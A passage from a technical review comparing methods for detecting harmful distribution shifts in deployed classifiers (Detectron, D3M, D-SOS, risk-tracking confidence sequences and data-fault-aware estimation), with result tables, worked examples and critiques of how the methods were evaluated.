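The table gives detection rates with 10 target inputs, then with 50. The deep ensemble consists of classifiers trained separately, but not trained to disagree, and uses the same entropy comparison. The last row shows D3M, a later method, which uses a significance level of 0.10 instead of the 0.05 used for the others.

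| Method | Heart disease records | CIFAR-10.1 | Lymph node slides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black box shift detection | 0.13, 0.46 | 0.07, 0.12 | 0.16, 0.87 |
| Deep kernel | 0.09, 0.27 | 0.24, 0.05 | 0.42, 0.69 |
| Deep ensemble, entropy | 0.13, 0.64 | 0.33, 0.68 | 0.14, 0.82 |
| Detectron, disagreement | 0.24, 0.82 | 0.37, 0.83 | 0.97, 0.96 |
| Detectron, entropy | 0.45, 1.00 | 0.35, 0.92 | 0.97, 1.00 |
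| D3M | 0.38, 0.69 | 0.40, 0.74 | 0.89, 0.99 |

Detectron has much higher power than black box shift detection (BBSD) and the deep kernel in small samples. However, all three shifts tested reduce accuracy, so the comparison can't show whether Detectron avoids flagging harmless shifts. Its supporting theorem doesn't settle this either, because a sufficiently reliable excess of disagreement on new inputs implies covariate shift but not a loss of accuracy.

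There is some evidence that detected shift is linked to model errors. On CIFAR-10.1, Ginsberg and colleagues used successive classifiers to remove images on which the classifiers disagreed with the deployed model, and the model's accuracy on the remaining images rose. The images removed first were therefore disproportionately ones that the model got wrong.

Disagreement can still be a misleading sign of harm. On COIL-100, a new classifier might learn to mislabel the backs of objects without losing accuracy on the fronts, which would suggest harm even if the deployed model labelled both correctly. Disagreement can also miss real harm when the type of model is very simple. A new classifier of that type may be unable to disagree with the deployed model without losing accuracy on the training data, even if the deployed model is wrong about the target inputs. Ginsberg and colleagues acknowledge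 this second limitation.

### D3M: disagreement without retraining

D3M, from Nguyen and colleagues, needs neither retraining nor the training data during deployment. The deployed model's last layer produces a probability distribution over the class scores instead of a single set of scores. The monitor draws 5,000 alternative sets of predictions for a window and records the highest rate at which any set disagrees with the model's main predictions. It raises an alarm if this rate is at or above the 1 − α quantile of the rates from 1,000 batches of held-out data.

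In the theory behind D3M, deterioration means that the model makes more errors in deployment than on the original distribution. Disagreement-based deterioration means that some other classifier, also accurate on the original distribution, disagrees with the model more often in deployment. If the correct labelling rule hasn't changed and is one of the classifiers under consideration, then deterioration implies disagreement-based deterioration, because the labelling rule disagrees with the model exactly where the model is wrong.

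Disagreement can rise even if the model hasn't deteriorated. A model that is always right can't deteriorate, but another classifier may match it on familiar inputs and disagree with it on new ones. Nguyen and colleagues claim that a rise of at least 2(κ + ε) does imply deterioration, where κ is an upper limit on the total variation distance and ε is an error tolerance. But a disagreement rate can't change by more than the total variation distance, so no real shift can cause a rise that large. Their guarantee against unnecessary alarms therefore covers only shifts that don't increase disagreement, a narrower class than shifts that don't reduce accuracy.

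D3M can also miss harmful shifts, however large the sample. If the alternative classifiers disagree with the model as much on the original distribution as in deployment, the detection rate stays close to the false alarm rate. Nguyen and colleagues suggest training a more accurate model to make this less likely.

The comparison in the table favors D3M in several ways. Nguyen and colleagues say they used α = 0.10 in all their experiments, but their figures for BBSD, the classifier test and the deep kernel are identical to those Ginsberg and colleagues published for α = 0.05. D3M therefore seems to have had a more lenient threshold than its competitors. Nguyen and colleagues also chose D3M's settings partly by how well they detected these shifts, which an operator can't do in advance, and reported only runs with a false alarm rate below 10%. They omitted Detectron's entropy version, which had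 a higher detection rate in eight of the nine comparisons.

Their hospital study is more informative because it includes a harmless shift. It used records of more than 200,000 patients from seven hospitals to predict death within 14 days. When they tested a model on successive half-years after its training period, its performance barely fell, and D3M raised fewer alarms than the baselines. They then trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and tested it on mixtures that included patients over 85. Performance dropped clearly, and all the methods detected the change. These results support D3M's aim of raising alarms only when a shift harms the model, but the study tested only one harmless change in one collection of records.

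### Testing whether the new sample is worse

The null hypothesis in D-SOS is that the new sample is not substantively worse than the reference sample, rather than that the two have the same distribution. The operator chooses a score for which higher values are worse, such as prediction uncertainty. The test statistic is an AUROC that measures how well this score ranks new inputs above reference inputs, with more weight on high scores.

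In an example with 150 iris flowers, the test's result depended on the score used. The test set was a random third of the flowers, so there was no shift, but a score from a domain classifier gave a p-value of about 0.004. Scores based on density, prediction error and prediction uncertainty gave no strong evidence that the test set was worse. This was only one split, so it doesn't establish how often a domain classifier causes such false alarms.

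In a second split, the test set contained the flowers from the densest parts of the data, so the density score showed nothing unusual. But the error and uncertainty scores both indicated a worse sample. The classifier often confuses two species that overlap in one of the dense regions, so typical inputs can still be difficult.

The prediction-error score measures harm directly but requires labels. The uncertainty score needs no labels, but it will miss errors that the model makes with confidence.

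### Tracking the error rate with labels

If labels arrive for at least some inputs, the operator can test for an increase in risk, the model's expected loss, which for ordinary classification can be the error rate. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) uses confidence sequences, which are confidence intervals that remain valid at all times simultaneously. The monitor raises an alarm when the lower limit for the risk in deployment exceeds the upper limit for the original risk plus a tolerance. The operator can check after every label without increasing the false alarm rate. A shift that keeps the risk within the tolerance is not meant to trigger an alarm.

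Suppose a model had an error rate of 8% on 2,000 labelled reference inputs. Hoeffding's inequality puts the upper limit on its true error rate on reference data at about 11%, and a tolerance of 5 points raises the alarm threshold to 16%. A simple confidence sequence that divides its error allowance over time needs about 400 labels to confirm the harm if the error rate in deployment is 30%, but more than 30,000 if it is 18%. Better confidence sequences need fewer labels, but small increases in risk still take many labels to confirm.

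These labels must come from a representative sample of the patients the classifier is used on. If the hospital learns the diagnosis only for patients the classifier flagged, it can't estimate how many cases the classifier missed.

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) tests whether the average risk since deployment exceeds the original risk. Prediction-powered methods use predicted labels for many inputs, then correct the resulting bias with a smaller number of true labels. An average over the whole deployment can be slow to show a late change. If the error rate is 8% for the first 9,000 inputs and 30% for the next 1,000, the average is only 10.2%.

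*Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) treats the problem as finding when the expected loss rises. On average, its method detects larger increases sooner.

### Population changes and data faults

The harm also depends on what caused the shift. Leest and colleagues give the example of a music streaming service that predicts which subscribers will leave. If recorded listening falls because people listen less, more of them are likely to cancel. If it falls because a database join failed and the software filled the missing values with zeros, subscribers are as likely to cancel as before. The recorded inputs may have the same distribution in both cases, and then a two-sample test on those inputs can't distinguish the two causes.

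Methods that estimate performance without current labels usually assume one of these causes. Importance weighting weights each labelled reference row by q(x)/p(x), which is correct if the label probabilities given the recorded features haven't changed. A failed join breaks this assumption because a recorded zero no longer means the subscriber is inactive. Optimal transport instead matches target rows to labelled reference rows and carries the labels over, which suits a fault that alters the records but not the subscribers' behaviour.

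The table shows the average error when Leest and colleagues used each method to estimate a classifier's F1 score, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall.

| Actual change | Assume no change in F1 | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less listening | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Failed join | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

If an estimate of the model's performance assumes the wrong cause for the shift, it can be less accurate than the old score. Leest and colleagues therefore reproduce the known fault on labelled reference data, for instance by deleting the same proportion of values. They then weight the rows to match the new population, using only variables that the fault didn't affect, and measure the model's performance on the weighted data. Across 12 tabular datasets with missing-data faults, their accuracy estimates were off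 by an average of 1.70 percentage points, compared with 2.55 for importance weighting and 3.38 for assuming no change.

In a 12-week simulation of monitoring for the streaming service, the join for user profiles failed for a substantial share of rows in week 6, but repairing it would hardly have improved the predictions. In week 12, replacing outdated listening data would have lowered the F1 score. The method missed a sharp fall in performance in week 8, when the proportion of subscribers who left nearly doubled. The faults in these experiments were artificial. The main results assume that the operator has already identified them, and errors grew when some remained unidentified.

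### The case for testing for any shift

A general shift test can run without labels. In the streaming simulation, labels arrived after 37 days, and in breast screening they can take up to four years. The risk monitor in the example above needed about 400 labels to confirm that the error rate had risen from 8% to 30%. By contrast, with 49 unlabelled inputs in each sample, KS tests on 32 features can detect a change of one standard deviation in one feature at least about half the time.

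Early detection matters most when a change is spreading. If a hospital installs a new scanner in one department first, a test may detect the different images before the model has made enough errors to measure. The hospital can then check the model on that scanner's images before installing more scanners.

A general test also doesn't require the operator to decide in advance what counts as harm. If accuracy falls from 90% to 60% for a group that makes up 5% of patients, overall accuracy falls by 1.5 percentage points, which is within the 5-point tolerance in the example. A test on embeddings could still detect the shift if enough of the images changed, but it wouldn't show that the errors had increased in this group.

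Detectron and D3M infer harm from unlabelled inputs, but they rely on the assumption that the correct labels for given inputs haven't changed, which unlabelled data can't verify. A two-sample test supports only the weaker conclusion that the inputs have changed. That is still a reason to collect new labels, because the accuracy before deployment was measured on a different distribution. The main drawback is the effort spent investigating harmless shifts, and frequent alarms may also lead staff to ignore the ones that matter.
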